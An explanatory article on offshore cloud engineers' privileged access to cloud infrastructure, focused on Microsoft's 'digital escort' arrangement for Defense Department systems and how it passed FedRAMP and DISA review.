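# Offshore engineers and support staff with privileged access to cloud infrastructure

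## What do offshore cloud staff do, and what can they reach?

Offshore cloud staff are engineers, support agents and technicians who help run a cloud provider's systems from a country other than the customer's. A bank, ministry or AI developer that rents computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud does not own the machines that hold its data, and the provider's staff keep those machines working. Some offshore staff have privileged access, which lets them inspect or change a system in ways an ordinary user cannot, for example through administrator rights on a server. Their location became a political issue in the United States in 2025, after news that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems.

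Most of what outsiders know about this access comes from the providers' own documentation, which describes how their controls should work. Providers rarely publish how often staff use exceptions to those controls.

### The layers of a cloud

The lowest layer of a cloud is the buildings, which house racks of servers and supply them with power and cooling. Each server normally has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can restart, reconfigure and update the server regardless of what its operating system does. The next layer is the hypervisor, a program that divides one server among several customers so that each appears to have a computer of its own. Customers' files usually sit on other machines, called storage nodes, which are connected to the servers by a network.

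The control plane is the provider's software that creates, configures, monitors and deletes customers' machines, storage and networks. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* distinguishes it from the data plane, the physical servers where customers' programs run. The control plane relays commands to start or stop a machine and collects readings on the servers' condition.

How much staff can reach depends on the layer where they work. A technician in a server hall can touch the machines in that hall, while an engineer with broad control-plane rights can act on machines in many countries from a laptop. Someone who controls a lower layer can usually interfere with what runs above it. For example, a hypervisor can normally read the memory of customers' virtual machines on its server, unless the hardware encrypts that memory (confidential computing) or the provider has left out any means of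 reading it, as AWS claims to have done.

### Why the work crosses borders

Much of what offshore cloud staff do is provide round-the-clock cover. A service that is promised to be available 99.99 percent of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes every three months, so somebody has to react within minutes at any hour. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of the company's book on running large systems, gives five minutes as a typical response time for user-facing services. By Google's calculation, a team at one site needs at least eight engineers if two are on call at once and each spends no more than 25 percent of their time on call. A team split between two sites needs about six at each. Google prefers two sites where there is enough work, partly because each can cover its own daytime ("follow the sun") and nobody has to work nights.

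So eight people in one place can do the job if they accept night duty. The two-site model also has critics in the industry. *Don't follow the sun*, by an engineering manager who ran such a rotation at Uber for several years, advises against it because it seems to fix the problem but never fully does. Spreading staff over time zones seems to be a choice, though there are good reasons for it.

Cloud providers also employ engineers offshore for reasons other than round-the-clock coverage. Few people understand the internals of any one storage or network system, so a provider hires them where it finds them. Engineers in India or Romania generally cost a US company less than engineers in Seattle. Developers also usually take turns on call for their own product, so the people best able to repair a service work wherever the company develops it.

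### Just-in-time access

Just-in-time access gives an administrator rights for one task and a limited time, after a request and an approval. The older practice was to give administrators permanent rights. At Microsoft, an engineer must first become eligible, which requires screening, training and a manager's approval, according to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*. An eligible engineer must still request access for each job that requires it. Software checks the request's scope and the engineer's identity, and a human approver may also have to agree.

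Google described a similar scheme in a 2024 account of how it protects its production services. An approved request makes the engineer a member of a "production role", typically for less than a day, which shortens the period in which someone could misuse the access. Members can read, write or delete the data that the role owns and run code with its authority. For much routine work, Google therefore limits what engineers can do by routing their commands through a "safe proxy", which accepts only a fixed set of commands and requires a second person's approval for the risky ones.

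Approval for an engineer's access usually comes from a colleague at the provider. Some services also let the customer approve or reject requests, through features such as Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google's Access Approval. The customer has to switch the feature on, and it covers only certain services. Under Microsoft's procedure, a request expires without granting access if the customer doesn't respond within four days.

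### Five roles

The table combines the providers' documentation with common industry practice. Its last column includes cases where a colleague gives approval and the customer has no part in the decision.

| Role | Normally sees | Can reach with approval | Can still reach without approval, or without the customer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support agent | The ticket, account details, data of low sensitivity | Customer data that bear on the ticket | Whatever the customer puts in the ticket |
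| On-call site reliability engineer | Alarms, health readings, output of safe commands | A production role or command session, for hours | Customer data in an outage; an emergency login when normal access fails |
| Product developer | Source code, logs, error reports | The same temporary rights; release of new code | Customer data that turn up by accident during troubleshooting |
| Hardware vendor's field engineer | The faulty machine and its error logs | The opened machine and its firmware | Other equipment within arm's reach |
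| Remote-hands technician | Racks, cables, indicator lights | Drives, memory and consoles inside a customer's enclosure | Power and cables of machines within reach |

Support agents have the most contact with customers and the least access. According to Google's 2025 description of privileged access, an agent helping a customer who has lost access to a storage "bucket" can see the bucket's name and similar details. At Microsoft, a support engineer starts with standard tools and data the service generates about itself. If these don't solve the problem, the engineer or a higher-level colleague requests just-in-time rights, and if they need customer data, that triggers the Lockbox request. Both companies also use outside firms for support, so the person who answers may be a contractor's employee.

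A site reliability engineer keeps a service running and responds to its alarms. Most of Google's staff cannot open a command session on a production machine. A few teams that work on the lowest layers can, with a colleague's authorization. An engineer may act alone only in a lockout, when the normal ways in have failed. Google stores the keys for that case offline and logs the whole session. A broader exception covers outages. When a service or tool fails, Google's engineers may use tools that reach customer data directly without the customer's approval, though they cannot bypass the list of people allowed to reach the resource. Microsoft likewise exempts emergencies from Lockbox, along with legal demands and cases where an engineer comes across data by accident, for instance while recording traffic on a network device. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, highlights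 the emergency and legal exemptions. Microsoft describes the emergencies as rare but does not say how many occur.

Product developers help when the on-call engineer cannot find the cause of a problem. On September 29, 2026, customers of Azure's OpenAI service in Sweden began to see errors. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert at 10:17 UTC, engineers were at work by 10:28, and Microsoft brought in further engineering teams at 11:21. The alert went out just after midday in Sweden and a little past three in the morning at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. A developer brought in during an incident can ask for the same temporary rights as the on-call engineer. But developers also write the code that the service runs, and this ordinary work gives them more reach than most logins would.

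The providers publish less about hardware vendors' field engineers, who work for the makers of servers, storage arrays or cooling equipment. These engineers replace parts, read diagnostic logs and may update firmware, including the management controller's. They are subject to the general rules for the server hall. Google opens its secure rack enclosures only to people with a valid reason and for a limited time. Microsoft's servers include a hardware root of trust, a component that checks whether the host, the management controller and the attached devices are genuine and unaltered, so a tampered part should fail the check.

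Remote hands are technicians at a data center who do physical work on instructions from someone elsewhere. Equinix, which rents out data-center space, sells the service by the hour. Equinix's *About Smart Hands* lists tasks such as switching a server off and on, replacing a disk drive or memory, running cables and taking photographs, all inside the customer's locked cage or cabinet. Customers also use the service as cover when their own IT staff are away, according to Equinix's *Smart Hands FAQs*. The technician has to be on site, so the offshore person in this arrangement is the one who sends the instructions. Microsoft encrypts all data on its storage devices and keeps the keys from data-center staff, so a drive stolen by a technician should be unreadable. Microsoft also encrypts network traffic, "with some exceptions."

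### One fault, from alert to repair

Single storage nodes fail often, and the system normally keeps running from other copies of the data. When a fault stops many nodes at once, people have to step in. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes one such case. Shortly before midnight local time on Friday, February 6, 2026, a transformer failed at a data center in the company's West US region. The generators started, but a control system did not switch the load to them, and the batteries ran out within minutes. Nine minutes after customers began to lose service, data-center and engineering teams were working on the fault together.

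Full power was back by 3:30 a.m. Four of the six affected groups of storage nodes recovered normally. In the other two, many nodes hung during startup because files they had to download arrived late or not at all. The automatic repair system could not fix this, so engineers worked on the nodes by hand. Storage fully recovered shortly after 11 a.m.

Microsoft does not say where those engineers were, but the documented procedures show what an engineer abroad would do. When the teams assembled, it was past midnight in California, just after 8 a.m. in Ireland and 1:30 p.m. in India. Microsoft lists Ireland and India among the countries where staff may need remote access to data. An on-call engineer in either country would first read the nodes' health data, which takes no special approval. If there was no automatic fix, the engineer would request temporary rights on the storage system, and a colleague,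 perhaps on a third continent, would grant them. The engineer could then restart or reconfigure the nodes remotely. If the nodes still hung, the engineer would next call the developers of the start-up software.

Work has to be done on site only when hardware breaks. An Australian outage in August 2023 ended with on-site repairs, after a voltage dip knocked out the cooling in two halls and the heat damaged storage hardware. Microsoft had three people on the campus that night, iTnews reported in *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. The damaged nodes could not send diagnostics, so technicians removed and reinserted components one at a time to find which ones kept each node from starting.

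### Four routes to a machine

An engineer abroad can affect a machine in four ways, and a control that closes one of them may leave the others open.

With direct login, an engineer opens a session on the machine or the control plane and types commands. Google says it is cutting back this access because someone with such a session can run any code, change a running program or steal credentials, and auditors find this hard to follow. AWS makes the strongest claims. It states that no operator, however senior, can log in to the Nitro-based servers of its main computing service, and that staff maintain them through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. In slides, AWS (2026) makes the same claim for AI accelerators.

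A remote worker can also direct someone else to type the commands. Equinix's *Submit a Smart Hands Order* describes Remote Console, a service Equinix is testing in which a customer leaves a laptop in its cage and an Equinix technician performs tasks on it during a video call. Microsoft used a similar arrangement on US defense systems, where screened "digital escorts" supervised unscreened engineers and often typed their commands. The log shows the typist's account, but the person who knows what the command will do may be thousands of miles away.

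Code in a routine update can affect a customer's machine without anyone opening a session on it. Google names the software supply chain and administrative access as the two main ways into its production services. On September 30, 2026, a batch of Azure security and operating-system updates resumed too quickly after a pause and accidentally overloaded part of the control plane. The problem spread with the updates through at least 33 regions, including Norway, Japan and South Africa, without anyone having to log in to each one. As a defense, Google requires a colleague to approve a change before it runs, and its system checks that the running program matches the reviewed code. Some early-stage work and experiments without sensitive data are exempt. AWS's promise about logins does not remove this route, because people still write and release the software that enforces the promise.

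The fourth kind of access is physical, which staff abroad can use only through a technician on site. Google uses the term "physical-to-logical space" for the gap between standing in front of a machine and controlling the programs running on it, which a person with a legitimate reason to be there might cross.

### Data, desk, passport, employer

Arguments about offshore staff often fail to distinguish between where the data are stored, where the engineer works, the engineer's citizenship and who employs the engineer. For example, an Indian citizen in Warsaw might work for a staffing firm under contract to a US provider and repair a database in Frankfurt. The data stay in Germany, the engineer is in the European Union but is not an EU citizen, and neither the customer nor the provider employs him.

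A promise about where data is stored does not settle who can access it. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is a commitment to store and process European customers' data in Europe, but Microsoft states in *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* that staff outside the boundary will still access some of that data remotely. As one method of access, Microsoft (2024) set up virtual desktops inside the EU that let staff elsewhere view snippets of data without copying them out. This protects customers worried about where their data is stored, but does much less for those worried about who can see it.

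Microsoft's lists of staff locations, in a version from around 2024, name 113 countries and territories for its own employees and 57 for contract staff, with China on both. The lists cover places where staff *may* need limited access, but don't show how many people have it or how often they use it. They were also hard to find. Computer Weekly reported that Sayers, an enterprise architect who has long worked on police systems, found the page only by filtering Microsoft's own search for the word "personnel".

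As for the employer, Microsoft divides the outside firms that handle customers' data into three categories, one of which supplies contract staff who work alongside Microsoft's own employees. Citizenship is the hardest of the four for a customer to learn. Security screening often depends on it, but a list of office locations does not reveal it.

### Frontier weights and GPU clouds

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce its answers. AWS has called their security "paramount" (AWSInsider, 2024). Frontier weights are those of the most capable models, and anyone who copies them can run the models without paying to train them and without the developer's safeguards. The weights are ordinary files kept on storage nodes, and while a model runs they are also in the memory of its servers, so the people who maintain either kind of machine work on hardware that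 holds a copy.

A GPU cloud is a company that rents out large clusters of AI processors (GPUs). Newer firms that do little else are often called neoclouds. GPU clouds have much the same layers as any other cloud, but some rent out whole servers without a hypervisor ("bare metal"). The customer then manages the operating system, while the provider manages the building, the network and the management controllers.

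## How did Microsoft's digital escorts work on US defense systems?

For nearly a decade, Microsoft's engineers in China and elsewhere worked on the Defense Department's cloud through digital escorts. The escorts were US citizens with security clearances and their own access to the restricted systems.

Most of what the public knows about the arrangement comes from reporting by the news organization ProPublica, beginning with *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025), and from Microsoft's and the Pentagon's responses. Several former Microsoft employees spoke to ProPublica under their own names. The working escort who described the daily routine stayed anonymous, so part of the detail relies on one person's account, although job advertisements from the escort's employer support much of it.

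### Why Microsoft wanted escorts

In 2011 the US government set up FedRAMP, the program that assesses and authorizes commercial cloud services for federal use. To sell these services, companies had to explain how they would ensure that staff working with sensitive federal data had the right authorizations and background checks. The Defense Department also required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft had large operations in India, China and the European Union, and many of the engineers who knew its cloud services did not meet that requirement.

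Microsoft assigned Indy Crowley, a senior program manager, to reassure officials. Crowley told Dudley and Burke that he had argued to FedRAMP's leaders that the company's foreign workforce added little risk. Federal agencies already used software from suppliers such as IBM, and when he asked one FedRAMP official about the code in such a product, the official could not be certain that only US citizens had worked on it. Crowley saw no reason to treat the cloud differently. He had a point about code, which can carry a foreign engineer's work into a system without any login. But that existing weakness is a poor reason to accept another, and a maintenance session lets an engineer act on a particular customer's live system.

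Defense officials made the most demands. They asked Crowley who from Microsoft would be "behind the curtain" and raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud directly. Crowley considered that a nonstarter because the extra labor costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government. He called escorts "the path of least resistance". Microsoft did not answer questions about his account. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who says he helped develop the concept from the start, said escorts also let the company get to market faster.

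Escorting was already an accepted practice in physical maintenance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards for federal agencies, had published guidelines for IT repairs in places such as restricted government offices. They required technicians who lacked a clearance or were not US citizens to work under the supervision of staff who were cleared, authorized and "technically qualified", to keep the technicians from seeing or reaching sensitive information.

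Microsoft's version kept the requirement that escorts hold a security clearance but had trouble meeting the requirement that they be technically qualified. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort model, said that only the people who worked on a cloud service would know how to fix a problem deep inside it. An escort who knew the service that well could have made the repair alone.

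By November 2015 Microsoft had applied for a patent on a wider scheme that included escorts. *Incident management to maintain control of restricted data in cloud computing environments* (Chattopadhyay, Knudson and colleagues, 2020) describes four ways of dealing with a fault. Software can repair it automatically, an engineer can trigger a remote operation without gaining access to the system, or an engineer can receive just-in-time access. In the fourth, the escort model, a member of the operating staff connects to the system with the engineer, who gets access while escorted. The 18 inventors include Nair and Tom Keane, then the corporate vice president in charge of Azure. The patent shows that Microsoft had considered alternatives to escorting, but not how often it used each one on defense systems.

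### An escorted session, step by step

A session started when an engineer filed a ticket requesting work on a government system. Engineers in China alone filed dozens a week, according to the anonymous escort. *DoD Secret Cleared Escort* (2024), a job advertisement from Insight Global, the staffing firm that employed this escort, lists sorting the tickets among colleagues as a duty. At this stage an escort could see who was asking and what for, but it was harder to judge whether the proposed work was the right fix, since the engineer was the expert. Microsoft told ProPublica that it also had an internal process called Lockbox, which reviewed whether a request was safe or raised concerns. How closely that review examined the commands is not public.

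The escort and the engineer then met in a Microsoft Teams chat, according to a July 2026 ProPublica podcast episode. The engineer might briefly describe the job, such as updating a firewall, installing an update to fix a bug or reviewing logs to find the source of a problem. The escort could compare this description with the ticket, but would have needed to know the service to judge whether the description was complete. Escorts found it hard to gain that knowledge on the job because the work varied so widely.

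The escort then connected to the government system using their own access. Escorts had the most control at this step. Erickson said they were mainly there to stop engineers from viewing passwords, customer data or personal information, accidentally or deliberately. That takes attention and some familiarity with the system, but much less skill than reviewing code.

Accounts differ on how much the engineer could see or do during the session. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, said that experts under escort had no "direct, hands-on access" and only advised the person doing the work. The Pentagon later used the term "view-only" for escorted foreign staff, so some of them could presumably watch the screen. In its advertisement, Insight Global mentioned both escorting people into the secured environment and running commands for them. Engineers may therefore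 have been able to see more in some sessions than in others.

To make the repair, the engineer sent a block of commands, and the escort pasted them into the federal cloud with little checking. An escort with some experience might notice a command that clearly did not fit the job, such as one that deleted files during a review of logs. Scripts were harder to check. A script is a file of commands that a computer runs in order, and its author can give it any name. Erickson told ProPublica that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious, escorts "would have no idea".

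To find out what such a script does, an escort would have to open it, understand each line and know the service well enough to predict the effect. Harmful lines can look normal. A firewall update, for example, allows some connections and blocks others, so the escort would have to know which connections the service needed. The anonymous escort similarly worried that an engineer could supply an update that let an outsider into the network.

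After running the commands, the escort passed the results back to the engineer, and the two continued troubleshooting if the problem remained. The escort also wrote notes for the ticket's history. An escort could usually tell whether the original problem was fixed, but would have had trouble telling whether anything else had changed. Escorts who suspected malicious activity were supposed to end the session and file an incident report.

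Erickson acknowledged that a developer could still do harm with an escort present, but said the escort provided "a recording and a witness." A recording is useful if somebody more skilled than the escort examines it later, and it may deter an engineer who expects such a review. The anonymous escort thought Microsoft or the government would certainly catch a malicious update eventually, but had "no idea" whether they would catch it before it caused damage.

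### Pay, skills and numbers

Microsoft engaged contacts at the defense company Lockheed Martin to hire escorts around 2016 and later used more subcontractors, typically staffing firms. Dudley and Burke identified at least two of them from LinkedIn profiles, Insight Global and Accenture's subsidiary ASM Research. The anonymous escort said Insight Global's team had roughly 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers and developers in China. The total number of sessions across all contractors, including those with engineers in India and Europe, is not public.

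Many escorts came from the military, where they had obtained their security clearances. Burke searched LinkedIn and listed more than 100 people who might know about the work, most of whom had recently left the armed forces. Hiring people who had already been through the clearance process was easier and saved employers time. The anonymous escort said people got these jobs for their clearances, not because they were software engineers.

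Insight Global's January 2024 advertisement offered $18 to $28 an hour. The main prerequisite was a Secret clearance, and ProPublica reported that most of the technical skills were "nice to have". But the advertisement also required experience in maintaining live systems, for example by installing security patches and renewing certificates. The list of required skills included experience with PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering computers, though only as "highly preferred", and the firm wanted people who could read and run commands that someone else had written. Programming, networking and Windows server administration were in the "nice to have" list.

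Someone who met these requirements could probably handle routine system administration, but that doesn't mean they could judge what a specialist's code would do. New hires also had to expect some idle time in their first months and use it for training.

Escorts were there to supervise the engineers, but Insight Global's advertisement described the job as "taking direction from the requesting engineers" and asked escorts to give them a good "customer experience". An escort who interrupted a repair to ask about an unfamiliar command would have delayed the engineer they were supposed to serve. The advertisement did not name Insight Global's client, but ProPublica found that it matched a former contractor's description of the Microsoft work.

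The advertised pay had risen by the time of the exposé. Insight Global's *DoD Secret Cleared Escort* (2025), posted six weeks before the exposé, listed the same duties and skills at $27 to $34 an hour. The firm told ProPublica that it evaluates each candidate's technical capabilities and provides training, and that the clearance is only "one piece of the puzzle". Microsoft said its contracts with such firms set out the technical tasks it expects escorts to perform. The anonymous escort said the training did not come close to closing the gap.

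### The data at stake

Escorts worked on systems that held the government's most sensitive data short of classified information. The Defense Department grades the sensitivity of cloud data by Impact Level, and Dudley and Burke place the escorted systems at levels 4 and 5, which cover controlled unclassified data. Some of this data directly supports military operations. By the government's definition, its loss or corruption could have "a severe or catastrophic adverse effect" on operations, assets and people.

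Some news reports also placed the escorts on classified networks. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*, for example, uses the phrase "classified networks". DISA's statement contradicts this. The agency said the department used escorts "in select unclassified environments" for problems that needed an expert from the supplier.

Microsoft used escorts for civilian departments too. In late July 2025, ProPublica reported that engineers in China and other countries had for years helped maintain the Government Community Cloud, a Microsoft service for sensitive but unclassified federal information. Its users included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used it for criminal and civil investigations and litigation.

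FedRAMP had approved this cloud for "moderate" impact information, whose loss would be serious but not catastrophic. Harry Coker, a former senior executive at the CIA and the National Security Agency, said a foreign intelligence service could still use what it learned there to "swim upstream" to more sensitive systems.

Microsoft confirmed that it had used a similar escort arrangement in the Government Community Cloud. It said it was "taking similar steps" there to those it had just taken for the Defense Department, but did not describe them. It promised to review over the following month whether more was needed. The company said it had disclosed the arrangement to FedRAMP but would not say whether the disclosure documents mentioned China.

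Among Microsoft's competitors, Google replied that its public-sector business had no digital escort program and that staff who met the government's location, citizenship and clearance rules supported its sensitive systems. Amazon Web Services said it did not use personnel in China to support federal contracts, and Oracle said it used no Chinese support for federal customers. The Amazon and Oracle statements do not rule out support from other countries.

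### Warnings from inside

People involved in the work objected from the beginning. When Crowley brought the concept back to Microsoft, a colleague who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed it as too risky. The colleague, who left before the company implemented it, told Dudley and Burke that Keane and Crowley dismissed the concerns, and that Keane had embraced the idea because it would let the company scale up. Crowley said he did not recall the discussion, and Keane did not respond to requests for comment.

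Erickson said he had no reason to suspect someone more because of their country of origin. That is a reasonable way to treat colleagues, but a foreign intelligence service can approach or pressure an honest engineer. The danger was known at the time. Around when Microsoft was developing the arrangement, an attack attributed to Chinese state-sponsored hackers exposed the personal information of more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for US security clearances.

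A project manager on the Lockheed Martin contract told a counterpart at Microsoft that the company had set the pay so low that the new hires might not have the "right eyes" for the job. The hiring went ahead. Years later, the anonymous Insight Global escort complained repeatedly about the knowledge gap to Microsoft and to Insight Global's lawyers, most recently in April 2025. According to the escort, Microsoft expressed thanks and Insight Global said it would take the matter under advisement.

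In 2024 Tom Schiller, who had briefly worked for Insight Global as a software developer, warned the Defense Department through a hotline and wrote to several members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him under oath, Schiller said, and spoke to three other people connected to the firm. In August 2024 the office closed the case after a preliminary analysis and referred his information to DISA's management. Less than a year later, when ProPublica asked DISA about digital escorts, a spokesperson consulted more than three dozen people there and reported that "literally no one" seemed to know anything about them.

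Schiller was a difficult source, which may have made his complaint easier to dismiss. He correctly described how escorting worked, but he also claimed that Microsoft was collaborating with the Chinese government, and ProPublica found no facts to support that.

### July and August 2025

ProPublica published its investigation on Tuesday, July 15, 2025. On Friday Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth which contractors used Chinese personnel on the department's systems. Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the Pentagon's cloud deals, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Microsoft to stop using engineers in China as tech support*. He wrote on X that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. Hours later Microsoft's communications chief, Frank Shaw, announced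 that no China-based engineering teams were still providing technical assistance for the department's cloud.

In August, Hegseth's office told ProPublica that its investigation into technology companies' use of foreign personnel was "complete" and had identified "a series of possible actions", which it would not describe. The office had also retreated from Hegseth's position on foreign engineers, saying that escorted support from abroad might be an acceptable risk, depending partly on which country the worker came from.

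Hegseth announced further measures in a video on August 27. The department had sent Microsoft a formal "letter of concern" documenting a breach of trust, and was requiring a third-party audit of the escort program, including the code and other submissions by Chinese nationals. In a separate investigation, the department's own experts would look for harm to its cloud systems. According to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*, the audit would cost taxpayers nothing, and all software vendors had to identify and end any Chinese involvement in the department's cloud.

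The letter was a fairly mild sanction. ProPublica explained that the more serious step, a "cure notice", can lead to contract termination if a company does not fix the problem. The department did not publish the letter. Microsoft was then one of four main contractors on a $9 billion cloud program, and DefenseScoop's report of the announcement does not mention any change to its place there.

Hegseth ended the use of Chinese nationals but did not say whether escorting itself would stop. Microsoft had declined to say in July whether it would keep using escorts. The work still exists in some form. In June 2026 a new Insight Global advertisement, *Cleared IT Specialist* (2026), offered $18 to $23 an hour for "virtual escort services" and running pre-written commands. The firm again did not name its client, so the advertisement does not prove that Microsoft still uses escorts on defense systems.

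### Microsoft's defense

Microsoft defended itself mainly by saying that the government had known about the arrangement and approved it. The company said its personnel and contractors followed US government requirements, and that it had described the escort model in the documents it submitted for authorization. The 2025 security plan that ProPublica obtained does mention "escorted access" for unscreened personnel, but not that they might be foreigners or work in China.

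The company also pointed out that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". Without a login, an engineer cannot browse a system unobserved, return at night or copy files to a private machine. But the restriction does much less to stop an engineer who wants to change the system, because the escort enters the commands the engineer has written.

Microsoft said the escorts were only one layer of protection. They received training on protecting sensitive data and on the commands used in these systems. Requests went through the Lockbox review, and the company used automated code reviews to detect vulnerabilities quickly. A spokesperson said in Fox News' *Espionage attempts by Iran and China uncovered* that everyone with privileged access had to pass a federally approved background check. According to a later statement, sessions were "tightly monitored". Nair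 noted that audit logs could alert Microsoft or the government to problems, and he considered the remaining risk minimal. Microsoft said it assumed that anyone with access to its live systems could pose a risk, whatever their role or location.

Some of these layers could catch what an escort missed. An analyst who knows the service might spot an odd change in a log, for example, and software can flag a known kind of malicious code in seconds. But background checks on escorts don't protect against an engineer abroad, and Microsoft has not made clear whether its automated reviews covered the commands that escorts pasted in. The company declined to give ProPublica the documents describing the arrangement, saying that publishing them could create a security risk. Outsiders can only weigh assurances from Microsoft and Nair against the account of an escort, who probably saw little of the monitoring.

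### The state of the inquiries

Neither the outside auditor nor the Pentagon's investigators appear to have published any findings by early October 2026. When Hegseth announced the audit, it was unclear who would carry it out. In December 2025, the Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment on the status of the two inquiries, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. The new law reported in that article required Hegseth to brief the congressional defense committees by June 1, 2026, so members of Congress may know more than the public. By July 2026, the Pentagon was telling ProPublica that it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

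No one has shown publicly that an engineer used the escort arrangement to steal data or sabotage a system. Coker wondered whether it might help explain some of China's successful attacks in recent years, but he offered no evidence. In the best-documented of those attacks, in 2023, Chinese hackers targeted federal officials and stole some 60,000 emails. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated and blamed security lapses at Microsoft. Its report does not mention digital escorts. Coker and John Sherman, a former Defense Department chief information officer, served on the board, and neither recalled any discussion of them.

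The lack of known incidents is modestly reassuring. It would be more reassuring if the escorts had been able to recognize an attack, or if the Pentagon had released the results of its search of the code.

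## How did the arrangement pass government review, and what do the rules now say?

Microsoft's escort arrangement passed review based on documents that mentioned escorts but not the engineers' nationality or location. In September 2025 the Defense Department barred staff from China and other adversarial countries from working on its cloud systems, and Congress wrote a similar ban into law that December. The rules are less clear about escorted engineers from other countries. Neither ban covers civilian agencies or private customers.

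### How a cloud service wins approval

A provider that wants to sell a cloud service to the Defense Department must meet two sets of requirements. FedRAMP sets security controls for the whole federal government, with separate baselines for "moderate" and "high" impact data. The department adds its own controls, called FedRAMP+. Its IT agency, DISA, explains them in a Security Requirements Guide that it revises every few months. A service that passes receives a "provisional authorization", which allows the provider to host the department's work.

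The provider writes a System Security Plan describing how it protects the service. It also hires and directly pays an outside firm, called a third-party assessment organization, to evaluate whether the service meets the requirements. Government officials then read the plan and decide whether its measures are acceptable. After that, the firm reassesses the service every year.

Much of the officials' work is therefore reading these plans, and they depend on the provider to include everything important. Outsiders have little chance of spotting an omission, because the Pentagon treats the information in the plans as proprietary.

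### Microsoft's plan of February 2025

ProPublica obtained a copy of the plan, dated February 28, 2025, that Microsoft submitted to DISA. Microsoft described escorts about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page document, in several paragraphs under the heading "Escorted Access". It distinguished staff who had passed background screening for Azure Government, its cloud for US government customers, from staff who had not. "Whenever non-screened personnel request access to Azure Government," the company wrote, a screened operator who already has access "provides escorted access".

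Microsoft did not mention anywhere in the plan that the unscreened staff included foreign engineers working abroad, or that it had operations in China. It also left out that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing firm. An official who read those paragraphs might have assumed that the escorts and the unscreened staff were all Microsoft engineers in the United States, and that the unscreened staff were only waiting for their background checks to clear.

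Microsoft told ProPublica that its security documents had used similar wording for years. The company had therefore disclosed the escort model, but not the facts most likely to worry a reader. Neither Microsoft nor the Defense Department commented on the omissions. Former federal officials said the vague wording had probably helped the arrangement win acceptance.

John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, had not heard of digital escorts before ProPublica's reporting. He called the episode a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor", meaning a question that listed every prohibited condition. He also wrote on LinkedIn that Microsoft needed to admit the practice was wrong.

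Sherman's explanation seems generous to the department. DISA had reissued its guide a month before the date on Microsoft's plan, and the guide required a background investigation for anyone with access to systems at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Microsoft's plan described giving access to people it had not screened. A reviewer could have asked who these people were and why Microsoft hadn't screened them, without needing a perfect question.

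DISA accepted the plan, and people familiar with the review told ProPublica that two senior DISA officials were among those involved. Neither official responded to messages. Hegseth's office did not answer when ProPublica asked whether anyone at DISA had understood that employees in China would be supporting the department's cloud. The record of the review is not public, so somebody may have asked about this at the time.

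### The company-paid assessor

Microsoft's assessor was Kratos, which describes itself on its website as the "guiding light" for organizations seeking government cloud contracts. Microsoft said it enlisted Kratos to take it through its first FedRAMP and Defense Department authorizations and to do the annual assessments afterwards.

Kratos had a better chance than DISA to notice who was being escorted. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, though never directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could include foreign workers. It said its work determines "if security controls are documented accurately", but did not say whether Microsoft had documented them accurately in this plan. Microsoft's sentence about escorted access was accurate but incomplete, so a firm that checked only for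 accuracy could have passed it.

An unnamed former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos on several accreditations made a harsher claim to ProPublica: "The government approved what we paid Kratos to tell the government to approve." Kratos "vehemently" denied that its services were pay for play. It pointed out that an independent nonprofit industry group accredits the company and audits its impartiality and competence. Microsoft said it had followed FedRAMP's process, which requires a certified assessor.

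A former official at the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, compared the system to a restaurant that hires and pays its own health inspector. This arrangement is common elsewhere. For example, listed companies pay the accountants who check their books, which can work if the accountants fear losing their license more than losing a client.

There is little public evidence against Kratos, and no published document shows that it concealed anything. But being paid by the client gives an assessor a bad incentive, because one who insists on details that the client would rather leave out may lose next year's contract. Having the government pay instead would remove that pressure, but it would not have been enough here if the assessor's job was still only to check that the plan was accurate.

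### GCC High: authorization despite doubts

FedRAMP's reviewers sometimes ask hard questions about a product, and it can still be authorized. In 2026 ProPublica reported on the authorization of Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a suite of Microsoft cloud services for highly sensitive government data. GCC High is separate from the Government Community Cloud, where Microsoft also used escorts. ProPublica based its account on internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

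FedRAMP began questioning GCC High in 2020, when it asked Microsoft for detailed diagrams of how the service encrypted data. Microsoft sent what the reviewers considered partial information, a little at a time. FedRAMP did not reject the application, and the review continued for most of five years.

In late 2024, the reviewers wrote in an internal report that Microsoft's "lack of proper detailed security documentation" had left them with a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the product anyway, with a kind of "buyer beware" notice for agencies.

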